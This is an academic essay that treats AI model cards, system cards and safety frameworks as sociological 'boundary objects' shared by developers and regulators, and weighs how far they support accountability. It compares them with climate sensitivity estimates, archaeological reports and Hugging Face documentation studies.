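# Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks as boundary objects between AI developers and regulators

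## Boundary objects, safety documents and accountability

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about the safety of their models, most commonly model cards, system cards and safety frameworks. Customers, journalists, investors, regulators and engineers who build on the models read them for different reasons. An engineer wants to know where a model fails, while a regulator may want to know whether the company kept its word. Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups use together but interpret differently, with enough shared structure for all of them to recognise it. The concept helps explain how one document can be useful to so many people. It also suggests why holding a company to what it wrote can be difficult, since each group may interpret the document differently.

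### The three documents

A model card is a short document on a trained AI model. The developer describes the model's intended use, test results and limits under headings that are much the same from one card to the next, so a programmer choosing between two models can go straight to the test results and ignore the rest.

A system card is a longer document, sometimes more than a hundred pages, that the developer publishes when it releases a model. It is called a "system" card because it covers the filters, monitoring and rules of use around the trained model as well as the model itself. The developer reports its safety tests, describes its safeguards and explains why it is releasing the model, so much of the card is a defence of a decision the company has already made.

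A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do when a model has them. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers first wrote these policies voluntarily. A framework published to meet a legal duty is a compliance framework, and its wording may differ from that of the voluntary policy. To check whether a company followed its framework, readers usually look for evidence in a system card.

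### The museum at Berkeley

The concept of the boundary object comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), in which the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer studied the first three decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to know how people with little in common had produced reliable science together. Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law had already argued that a scientist enlists allies by recasting their concerns as his own, then makes himself the gatekeeper everyone has to pass. Star and Griesemer thought this account too one-sided for Berkeley, where several people were enlisting each other at the same time and none could override the others' interests without losing their cooperation.

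Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to fill a gap in Darwin's theory by explaining how environments themselves evolve. Darwin had made natural selection the chief mechanism of adaptation but had written little about the environmental forces that drive it. Grinnell needed detailed records of which animals lived where, at what season and time of day, from the same places over decades. He also wanted to raise the museum's standing. In 1907 he urged that the museum's own staff, rather than the federal Biological Survey, study a collection of Alaskan mammals, even though they would take longer, because "We want to establish a center of authority on this coast."

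He was writing to Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, who founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, salaries and expeditions. She also contributed over 20,000 specimens, approved spending in minute detail, and hired and fired staff. She had little interest in evolutionary theory. She saw California's animals disappearing as settlement spread and wanted a careful record of them while one was still possible. The amateur collectors who worked with the museum also wanted this record. They liked camping in the wilderness, too, and hoped a link with professional scientists would give their conservation work some legitimacy.

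Trappers mostly wanted money, though some would swap an animal the museum valued for one they could eat. In 1911 Alexander complained that two skulls from a trapper named Knowles had arrived broken. She wrote that it was next to impossible to persuade such men to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, and that the extra care in skinning annoyed them. The university's administrators were trying to compete with the older universities in the east, and they valued the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in. When the university president wrote to Alexander about her work in terms of dollars, she took it badly, and Grinnell advised her to consider the president's limitations.

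All these people dealt in the same dead animals but valued them differently. Trappers valued a skin for its price, while Alexander and the amateurs saw it as a preserved piece of California. Grinnell considered it close to worthless until it had a label and a page of field notes, since his real objects of study were lists and maps. He and his staff used the labels and notes to compile a check-list of the species and subspecies in an area. They plotted the range of each and mapped groups of species whose ranges ended in the same places. They then laid these maps over maps of physical conditions such as temperature or rainfall. Where the edge of a group followed a line on the map of conditions, that condition might be what limited the animals' range. People could sell animals to the museum without knowing any of this.

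The collectors did have to follow instructions. Grinnell told them to number everything from an expedition in a single series, record the exact place of capture, including altitude and county, enter the data in a fixed order and punctuate carefully. They were to write full notes even on matters of no apparent value, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need. Star and Griesemer call this methods standardization and give it equal credit for the museum's success. Grinnell prescribed only the method of collecting, so a collector could hold any view of evolution, or none, and still fill in the notebook correctly. The rules had to be strict enough to make the records comparable, but not so demanding that collectors, whose fieldwork was already hard, would refuse to follow them.

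A boundary object, on their definition, is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" of the several parties and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". It has a loose structure when the groups use it in common and a tight one when a single group puts it to work. A tagged bird, for example, was simply a bird from a certain county to everyone who handled it, and became a point on an ecological map in Grinnell's office. Star and Griesemer found four types, and did not regard the list as complete:

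- Repositories are ordered piles of things with a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People take what they need without having to negotiate their purposes with one another.
- Ideal types are descriptions that fit no single case exactly and can therefore fit many roughly. The species is their example, since no specimen is the species.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites. Biologists' maps had the same state border around shaded "life zones".
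- Standardized forms are fixed sets of fields that different people fill in and read in the same order, like the form that a collector completed for each animal. Information can then travel a long way without changing, at the price of dropping whatever local uncertainty the form has no field for.

The model card is a standardized form. A long system card is more like a repository, in which a biosecurity specialist and a financial analyst can each read the chapter relevant to their work. A capability threshold resembles an ideal type when the developer describes the dangerous ability in general terms and leaves the details to whoever runs the tests.

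### What later readers left out

As the concept spread into management, design, medicine and computer science, Star came to think that much of it had been lost. She restated it in 2010 in *This Is Not a Boundary Object*. In the abstract of the French version, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (Star, 2010), she names three components. The first is interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can read the same object or text differently. The second is the structure of needs and arrangements, for both information and work, from which the object grows. The label at Berkeley, for example, had a place for altitude because somebody's work depended on it. The third is that people move back and forth between the loose version they share and the precise versions each group makes for itself.

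Star complained that most writers had kept interpretive flexibility and forgotten the rest, or had confused it with the movement back and forth. Her complaint has force because nearly everything is open to more than one reading. A national flag means different things to different citizens, but they are not using it to get a job done. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a teaching guide to Star's work, likewise stresses that the groups have different interests but share a need for information and have work they must do together. Pascale Trompette and Dominique Vinck made a similar diagnosis a year before Star, in *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera* (2009). They argue that later authors lost sight of the invisible infrastructure, meaning the conventions, standards and norms that come with an object. They add that some authors attach the label and then seem to feel excused from further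 analysis.

To call a system card a boundary object, one must show what, if anything, readers such as a journalist and a regulator are doing together, and which shared conventions, such as common benchmarks or release procedures, let both understand it. Showing that they read the card differently is easier, but it isn't enough. Some readers of safety documents may not meet this requirement. For example, an investor who skims a system card for signs of a lawsuit has no evident joint task with the engineer who wrote it.

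Star also described what tends to happen to boundary objects over time. People, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try to control the movement between loose and precise versions. They try, in a sentence of Star's quoted on the researcher Samuel Moore's blog, "to standardize and make equivalent the ill-structured and well-structured aspects" of the object, so that the shared version means exactly what it means in each local use. If they succeed, the object becomes a standard and, together with others like it, infrastructure that people stop noticing until it breaks. But no standard fits everybody, so some cases end up in residual categories such as "other". In Star's account, the people who live with those cases eventually form groups and make new boundary objects. A regulator who prescribes the contents of a safety document is acting as the administrator in this cycle.

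### Vagueness, negotiation and politics

Strategic ambiguity is a concept closely related to the boundary object. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg introduced it in a 1984 article, *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, to describe being vague on purpose. For example, when a manager announces a commitment to "excellence", staff can agree on the word while disagreeing about what it involves, and the manager can later deny having promised anything specific.

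The museum's labels were specific. They gave a date, a county and an altitude, but the groups differed over what these facts were useful for. So a boundary object can be flexible because of how people use it, whereas strategic ambiguity always comes from the speaker's choice of words. An observer can establish that a text is a boundary object by watching what the groups do with it. Establishing strategic ambiguity requires knowing what the author intended, and outsiders seldom see the drafts or internal messages they would need to find out. Two incompatible readings of a company's policy do not prove that the company planned them. A safety framework could be both a boundary object and strategically ambiguous.

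The other related concept is the boundary negotiating artifact, Charlotte Lee's term for things people use to push and settle the boundaries between groups. For *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) followed the design of a travelling exhibition on wild and domestic dogs between December 2001 and March 2003, spending more than two hundred hours with the team. In her most telling example, the exhibition's scientific curators wrote a long narrative with a chapter for each section. They considered it the plan, but the museum's educators treated it as source material for a shorter narrative of their own, in which they moved, merged and numbered topics. One curator was stunned to find whole concepts changed or gone. The educators' narrative replaced the curators' as the document that directed everyone's work, and the educators' wall labels later replaced that narrative. Meanwhile, one of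 the exhibit designers annoyed the educators by drawing "concept maps" that reopened the order of topics.

Lee calls such texts structuring artifacts. She distinguishes four further kinds: private notes and sketches that people make to explain things to themselves, proposals that they put to the group, compilations that align two groups long enough to pass on information, and artifacts that one group borrows from another for a purpose the maker didn't intend. None of them moves smoothly between groups. Lee thinks one table that a designer made for the graphic artists was almost a boundary object, but fell short because the designer had invented the fields as she went along and had to explain to the artists how to read it.

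Lee argues that boundary objects depend on standards that somebody has already established. Star and Griesemer could take these for granted because Grinnell and Alexander had the authority to impose them. In new and unsettled work, people have no such standards and fight over the documents instead. Lee suggests that boundary negotiating artifacts may be the predecessors of boundary objects, and she insists that an object's status depends on its use and can change. This caution seems right for safety documents, which are still new. A model card with familiar headings may already pass between groups without much explanation. A safety framework whose readers disagree on whether it is a plan or raw material looks more like the curators' narrative.

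In *Innovation and Knowledge Sharing Across Professional Boundaries* (2010), Chris Kimble, Corinne Grenier and Karine Goglio-Primard object that researchers who use the concept neglect politics. Star and Griesemer had admitted a managerial bias, since the university's archives had kept the papers of the director and the patron and far less from the collectors. They also thanked an anonymous referee for drawing their attention to conflict and authority. But they contrasted boundary objects with coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's view. *Boundary Objects*, another short guide to the 1989 article, takes this contrast to imply that boundary objects are the more egalitarian way of working. Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard doubt that this holds in general. They compared two groups of IT professionals with a network of healthcare professionals and paid attention to the brokers,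 the people who mediate between groups. The brokers selected the boundary object, sometimes to balance the parties and sometimes to help control them. Isto Huvila made a similar objection in a study of archaeological reports.

The objection applies more strongly to AI safety documents than it did to the Berkeley museum. Star and Griesemer write that the museum's boundary objects emerged from the work and that no individual or group engineered them as such. If a safety framework is a boundary object, one of the parties controls it. The company alone writes the framework, selects its headings, sets its thresholds, decides when to publish it and can revise it afterwards.

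### Accountability

Regulators and critics often hope that publication will make developers accountable. Whether it does depends on what accountability means. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum must be able to question the actor about both its conduct and the adequacy of the information. It may then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

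Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences for the actor. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because, without the possibility of a sanction, the actor only supplies information and commits itself to nothing. In his view, a penalty does not have to be imposed, and informal consequences count, such as the bad publicity that helped end the career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The forum can also rely on others to act, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister.

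Transparency alone does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense. He writes that freedom of information may give a forum what it needs, but that transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum, and that informing the general public is not giving an account. He was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition allows any organisation to be the actor, so it can also be applied to companies. A developer that posts a system card on its website has informed the public, but accountability begins only when a specific body can ask questions about the card, pass judgement and attach consequences to that judgement. Many safety documents are voluntary in origin. This does not in itself rule out accountability, because Bovens accepts obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits, but the documents may lack a forum with the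 right to question the developer.

A developer that publishes a safety document may also have to answer to too many forums. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, each of which asks for different information and applies different criteria. He calls this the problem of many eyes. Courts are the least ambiguous forum, since they work from detailed legal standards. Interest groups and the wider public are the most doubtful, because they often cannot pass a judgement that carries consequences. Forums face the reverse problem of many hands, because an outsider can rarely tell who inside a large organisation did what. Courts and regulators commonly avoid this problem by holding the organisation responsible as a whole, which is the obvious approach when a company publishes a document in its own name.

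### Four questions and an argument

Bovens's own questions for mapping accountability are to whom an actor answers, who the actor is, about what, and why. They leave out the document itself, and with it the possibility that the forum and the actor read the same account differently. Star and Griesemer examined shared objects closely but had little reason to ask about sanctions. Putting the two together gives four questions for any safety document:

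1. What stays the same for all readers? This is the robust part of a boundary object, the structure by which everyone recognises it.
2. How does each reader use the document? Here the answer has to go beyond opinions of the text to the work that each group does with it.
3. Who decides when readings conflict? Lee's curators and educators had no agreed answer, and Kimble and colleagues show why the answer is likely to be political.
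4. What then follows for the author? Without some possible consequence, on Bovens's definition, there is no accountability.

At the museum, people used the same specimen, with its label and notes, in different ways. The trapper sold it, the amateurs took pride in it and Grinnell mapped it. Grinnell's rules, backed by Alexander's money, settled disagreements about whether a specimen was good enough. A trapper whose work fell short risked losing his buyer, although Alexander kept one trapper, Knowles, on a little longer in the hope that he might get a panther. The people who supplied specimens answered to the person who wrote the rules, whereas a developer that publishes a voluntary safety document both supplies the document and writes the rules for it.

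The difficulty for accountability can now be set out as premises and a conclusion.

1. The groups that use a safety document want different things from it and do not agree on everything it means.
2. Groups that disagree can still cooperate by means of a text, but they need a flexible one, with room for each group's reading.
3. A forum that judges a developer against a text needs one settled reading, because it must establish what the developer undertook before it can find that the developer failed to do it.
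4. Therefore the flexibility that makes a safety document useful for cooperation makes it harder to use for judgement, unless someone has the authority to settle the reading.

Premise 2 is the most open to objection. Grinnell's labels served every group, yet no one could dispute the date or county they recorded. If safety documents could likewise state fixed facts and leave each reader to work out their significance, cooperation would not need flexible wording and most of the conflict would disappear. Test scores come close to this, but commitments rarely do. A promise of "adequate" safeguards at some threshold contains a judgement that people will make differently, and a forum will want to enforce that very promise. The argument therefore holds better for safety frameworks than for model cards.

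Premise 3 needs a qualification about time. A text can stay open to several readings for years and acquire a single one only when a case requires it, as happens every day when courts interpret loose contracts and statutes. Different forums may also settle on different readings of the same sentence, as the problem of many eyes suggests. The premise requires only that a forum be able to enforce its reading over the author's. Bovens notes that actors anticipate the verdicts of their forums and adjust their policies in advance, which he counts among the benefits of accountability. But they can also adjust their prose. A developer that expects a court or regulator to fix the meaning of its sentences has a reason to write fewer or vaguer ones, and engineers and customers would then lose information they now get.

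## Two earlier cases: climate estimates and archaeological reports

The argument above depends on its second premise, that groups who disagree need a flexible text to cooperate. Two studies of documents that passed between experts and officials allow a test of this premise. One follows a temperature range that climate scientists left unchanged for two decades, and the other examines the reports archaeologists write after an excavation. In both cases, people may instead have cooperated because somebody had the authority to require it or because they were following a routine.

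### The range that stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The gas alone would add about 1 °C, and feedbacks would add the rest. Melting ice and snow, for instance, expose a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* (2018) explains that clouds are an especially difficult feedback because their net effect is complex and hard to model precisely.

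The range dates from July 1979, when a study group under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Part of its task, according to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), was to summarise what scientists understood "for the benefit of policymakers". The group had two climate models, one giving 2 °C and the other 4 °C. According to Gavin Schmidt's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), Charney took the average, 3 °C, and allowed half a degree of error beyond each model's result. Schmidt, a climate modeller, admits that the calculation was not very sophisticated. The range nevertheless still appeared in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments.

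*Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), by van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven, Shackley and colleagues, examines why the estimate had stayed the same since 1979 even though climate science had changed dramatically. It concludes that scientists kept the numbers but adapted what they meant. Bård Lahn retells the case in *Boundary Objects*, a chapter on the IPCC. The change in meaning is easiest to follow from one group to the next.

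Modellers originally used climate sensitivity to compare their models. They doubled the carbon dioxide in each model, waited for the simulated climate to settle and recorded how much it had warmed. They took the range of results as a measure of how far the models differed.

The scientists who wrote assessments had to make these results usable for officials, so they made the range a shorthand for how much warming to expect, which took judgement. The models in the IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave values from 1.9 to 5.2 °C. The scientists noted that newer treatments of clouds produced lower values. They decided that the results did not justify changing the accepted range, but they moved the best guess within it to 2.5 °C.

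Policymakers took the range to describe a measured property of the planet, with a margin of error. Bert Bolin, then the IPCC's chair, made the range one of his key messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995. Governments' interest then gave researchers a new reason to estimate climate sensitivity as a real property of the climate. Earlier, they had needed the figure only to compare models.

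Van der Sluijs and colleagues call the range an "anchoring device". Modellers could revise how they represented clouds and oceans, and officials could plan around a familiar figure, without the two groups agreeing on exactly what it described. Van der Sluijs and colleagues see this as an implicit social contract, in which scientists and policy specialists let the same concept have different, unstated meanings in their own work. They argue that the imprecision was useful and that better analysis alone would not have removed it.

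It also had drawbacks. The figure describes the climate after it has finished adjusting, which takes centuries, but most policy deals with the next few decades. It leaves out slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets. For a long time the range came without probabilities, so an official could not tell whether 4.5 °C was nearly as likely as 3 °C, or how seriously to take 6 °C. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, warned that numerical estimates of the expected outcome become fixed in policymakers' minds, and that a consensus may leave out or play down the more extreme possibilities. The unchanged numbers also made it hard to see how much scientists had changed their minds about the underlying processes. Van der Sluijs (2010) later complained that the IPCC's search for consensus gave too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, and that in the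 Netherlands it had held back a full political debate about climate.

### How the range narrowed

In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of the range to 2 °C and gave 3 °C as its best estimate. In 2013 it went back to 1.5 to 4.5 °C, partly because studies of the warming observed so far had produced lower values. It gave no best estimate because the different kinds of evidence disagreed. Charney's group had reached the same range by putting a margin around the results of two models, but the IPCC now gave the true value at least a 66% chance of lying within it.

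Pearce (2013) suggested that sceptics might come to welcome the absence of a best estimate as an attempt by scientists to restore standards in reporting uncertainty and to hand decisions back to politicians. A reader commenting on the post objected that a range alone does not show how the values are distributed within it, which anyone weighing a policy would need to know.

The lasting change came in 2020, when an international team combined three kinds of evidence: what scientists know about the individual feedbacks, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. A climate sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and the cooling of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The team used Bayesian statistics to calculate how probable each value was from all the evidence, and found a 66% range of 2.6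 to 3.9 °C. Other reasonable assumptions could widen the range to 2.3 to 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, half as wide as Charney's, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

The team first had to choose a definition of climate sensitivity. Several are in use, and according to a post about the 2020 assessment on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, researchers always have to translate between them. The team chose "effective" sensitivity, which modellers calculate from 150 simulated years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In most models it is slightly lower than the equilibrium value.

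Some scientists reject the narrower range. In *Global warming in the pipeline*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2022) estimate a sensitivity of 1.2 ± 0.3 °C for each extra watt of heating per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly four watts per square metre, so it would cause nearly 5 °C of warming. They too rely on the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods, since a larger difference implies a more sensitive climate. But both sides now state which quantity they are estimating and what evidence they use, so other scientists can check who is right. This was much harder when the range had several meanings at once.

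### What kept climate scientists and governments together

The simplest explanation for the stable range is that the evidence did not improve, though this does not fully account for the decision in 1990. Schmidt offers roughly this explanation, writing that individual analyses had generally failed to improve much on the first estimate. The 2021 range supports him because it lies wholly inside the old one. In 1990, however, the authors had a scientific reason to distrust the highest model results, but the evidence did not require a limit of 4.5 °C rather than 5 °C. The familiar number probably had an advantage because nobody had to explain it to governments again.

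The IPCC changed the range in 2007, 2013 and 2021, and the negotiations went on, so by then cooperation did not depend on a fixed range. A stable range may still have helped hold people together earlier. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that governments no longer needed consensus as badly as before, because the general credibility of climate science was established.

A scientific conference at Villach, Austria, gave governments the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1985. Pearce and Mahony (2023) write that many people thought the strong consensus statements of those years were insufficient to drive political action, given how complex the politics were. A small, underfunded advisory group set up in 1986 was arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988, after negotiations involving the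 US government. The same flexible range had been available for years without producing this degree of cooperation. Governments took it up through the IPCC, which they had set up themselves and whose summaries they approve line by line.

Two further examples in Lahn's chapter support opposite conclusions. Global warming potentials are conversion rates that express amounts of methane and other greenhouse gases as equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. The rate depends heavily on the number of years counted, because some gases leave the air much sooner than others. In 1990, IPCC scientists offered three time horizons "as candidates for discussion". Negotiators wanted a single rate for emission targets and carbon trading, and the UN climate convention adopted the metric for that purpose. Scientists kept debating the metric, but an authority had settled its interpretation for official use, and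 cooperation continued.

The "Bali Box", by contrast, lost its authority. It was a table in the IPCC's 2007 report that showed how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2 °C. A fairly broad set of negotiators accepted it as a basis for sharing the effort, until the scientists behind the numbers published an analysis that also quantified cuts for developing countries and critics attacked those figures as unfair. The original table had worked partly because it left the contentious question of developing countries' cuts open, and no one could impose an answer once the scientists had raised it. This is the best evidence in the climate literature for the premise that cooperation needs flexibility.

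These readers had little power to penalize the scientists who wrote the estimate. If the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C had proved wrong, colleagues and the press would have criticized the scientists, but no official body was responsible for finding them at fault. They could therefore let the range's meaning shift without anyone holding them to an earlier meaning.

### Huvila and the archaeological report

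In *The politics of boundary objects* (2011), the information scientist Isto Huvila argues that such documents are never neutral. He studies archaeological reports and the communities with conflicting interests that use them. He draws on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who hold that no social meaning is ever finally fixed. Groups compete to fix it by connecting ideas in their own way, and a group has hegemony when others accept its way as the ordinary one. Huvila concludes that creating or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention" (quoted in the teaching guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*). On this view, whoever writes a report is trying to get its users to accept some of the writer's own way of connecting ideas.

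Excavation destroys what it studies, so when an archaeologist records a dark patch of soil as a hearth and then digs it away, the record settles what the patch was for most later readers. In *Awkwardness of becoming a boundary object* (2016), Huvila calls the archaeological report the boundary object par excellence between field archaeologists, heritage managers and land developers. The archaeologist uses it to present findings, the heritage manager needs it as a record of what has gone from the landscape, and the developer mainly needs the work finished so that building can start.

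The word "always" weakens Huvila's claim that reports are attempts at hegemony. Every report has headings and categories, so every report would count as an attempt, and it is hard to imagine a document that would disprove the claim. An attempt can also fail. In a later review, *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016) observe that a document can contain conflicting perspectives, which suggests that the author's order does not have to displace everyone else's. Geoffrey Bowker and Star apply the concept of a boundary object only where the parties are relatively equal, and exclude, for example, the weights and measures that colonial rulers imposed. On their view, a report that achieved complete hegemony would no longer be a boundary object.

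Huvila's theory shows how a report might exercise power, but we also need to know who can make others comply. *A Turn Towards the Digital* (Löwenborg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in Sweden. The National Heritage Board writes the general rules. A county administrative board decides whether to allow an excavation and which archaeologists will carry it out. The land developer pays but has no say in the requirements or the choice of bidder. The county board must approve the results before they become public, and it marks a project as concluded only when the archaeologists have registered all the required information. Since the board also awards future contracts, most archaeologists take great care to follow its requirements.

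Whoever writes a Swedish report therefore imposes some order on later readers, but within limits that the county board sets and enforces. Löwenborg and colleagues say that compliance is generally high, though they give no figures, and they credit both the common digital system and the board's power over contracts. This authority and routine are enough to explain why the reports keep arriving in a usable state. So many people want the reports because they have different purposes for them.

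By comparison, archaeologists had plenty of freedom over the raw digital records from the same excavations, but this did not help anyone else use the data. Archaeologists are supposed to archive these records, but the rules don't specify in detail which ones to deliver, and archaeologists largely make the selection themselves. Few museums can store the files, and a private company's data disappear if it closes. Many teams use the same software, but a project that collected about 3,700 of its databases found significant differences in how people had described what they dug up. Nobody outside the organisations that made the databases had combined them for analysis. In *'If we just knew who should do it'* (2016), based on interviews with 16 people who work with archaeological archives, Huvila found that the main problem was that no one tried to take control of the process.

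The second premise therefore needs narrowing, because flexible wording seems to matter most where nobody can compel the parties to agree. In Sweden the county board can refuse to approve a report and give the next contract to someone else, so cooperation doesn't require vague wording. The IPCC had no such power over modellers or governments, and a range that each could interpret in its own way helped them keep working from the same figure.

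## Model cards: a developers' form that regulators came to read

Developers were publishing model cards before any law required them to. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every trained model. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to the fact that users kept discovering a model's errors only after a company had put it to work. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about these errors from the documentation, if there was any.

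The proposed card has nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model and when, the version, the licence and an address for questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might change how well the model works.
- Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
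- Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on.
- Training data: what the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it.
- Quantitative analyses: test results for each group, and for combinations such as age and gender.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

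Developers could adapt these sections to the model and its readers, and did not have to reveal proprietary training methods. Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader. Five build models, use them in products or choose between them. The other two are policymakers, who can learn how a system might fail in ways that affect people, and the people affected, who might use the card "to pursue remedies".

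### A smile detector and its card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They tested the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and reported four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong. All four rates fell between 4% and 14%.

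"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also breaks the results down by age, by gender and by the two combined. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that a larger share of the smiles the model detected on them were false. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The paper concludes that the model might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" from a set of pictures, where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, but that using it on a diverse audience might be inadvisable. It also notes that the dataset had no labels for skin type, although earlier research had linked skin type to disproportionate errors.

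Readers can agree on these figures and still disagree about which matter most. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the people who run a surveillance system may want a low false negative rate so that they don't miss anyone, while the people under surveillance may prefer a low false positive rate. The paper advises developers to list all the rates and explain which they prioritize. Like Grinnell's labels, the error rates are useful to both groups without being vague.

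### What readers do with "intended use"

The intended-use section leaves the developer more room for judgement. The smile detector's card lists uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs for fun, describing pictures to blind people, and finding smiling photos automatically. It describes the model as intended particularly for younger audiences. It rules out emotion detection because the labels recorded how a face looked, not what the person felt.

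An engineer can use this section to decide whether to build on the model. For example, they could go ahead with an app that finds holiday photos, but would learn that the data do not support measuring customers' moods.

A supplier can use the same lines to limit its responsibility. If an employer ran the smile detector on video interviews to score applicants' enthusiasm, the supplier could reply that it had ruled out this use in the card. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, which can protect the manufacturer as well as the buyer.

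An auditor can use the model card as a standard to check against. If the detector were used in an app for retirement homes, the auditor could compare that use with the younger audience stated in the card, look up the error rates for older men and report a mismatch. But the finding would count mainly against whoever deployed the model, since the supplier had warned them.

How much an auditor can check depends on how the developer words the intended-use section. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. In their second example, a card for a model that scores how toxic online comments are, they wrote that the model was for "a wide range of use cases", which hardly excludes anything, but not for fully automated moderation. An auditor can test the second statement by finding out whether a person reviews the model's decisions.

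"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that this freedom is a weakness, because a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. The paper considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and it recommends outside audits as well. Mitchell and colleagues supplied the headings for a standardized form, but nobody had Grinnell's power to reject a badly completed one.

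### What developers filled in

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, adopted the model card as a text file stored with each model, which let researchers study cards in bulk. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them. The models with cards were fewer than half of the total but accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

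Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of the cards had a section on training. Only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact, and software generated most of the environmental sections automatically. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the shares were higher, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

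Of the sections on use, 58% described the task the model was for, but only 8% mentioned improper uses. Disclaimers, such as a note that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool, appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections, but in about 89% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Liang and colleagues attribute the disclaimers to how easily anyone can download and deploy a model from the site. Self-protection is also a likely motive, since the developers of popular models have the most strangers who might blame them, though the text of a card is not enough to establish this.

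The same researchers tested whether model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately. This gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but the researchers did not measure whether users went on to choose more suitable models or use them more safely.

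More developers now provide a card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3.03 million models on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found a card for 66.4% of them. The study checked only that the file existed, so an empty one would count. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a card for all but two of the 500 models most downloaded in January 2026.

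The contents seem to have improved much less. Chae and colleagues found safety-related terms in three-quarters of the 500 cards, but often the developer had written only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without reporting how it was tested or when it failed. How much a card contained depended on which company wrote it and hardly at all on the model's popularity. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 cards, likewise reports that many mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but few described them in depth, while over 90% described the model's architecture and performance measures.

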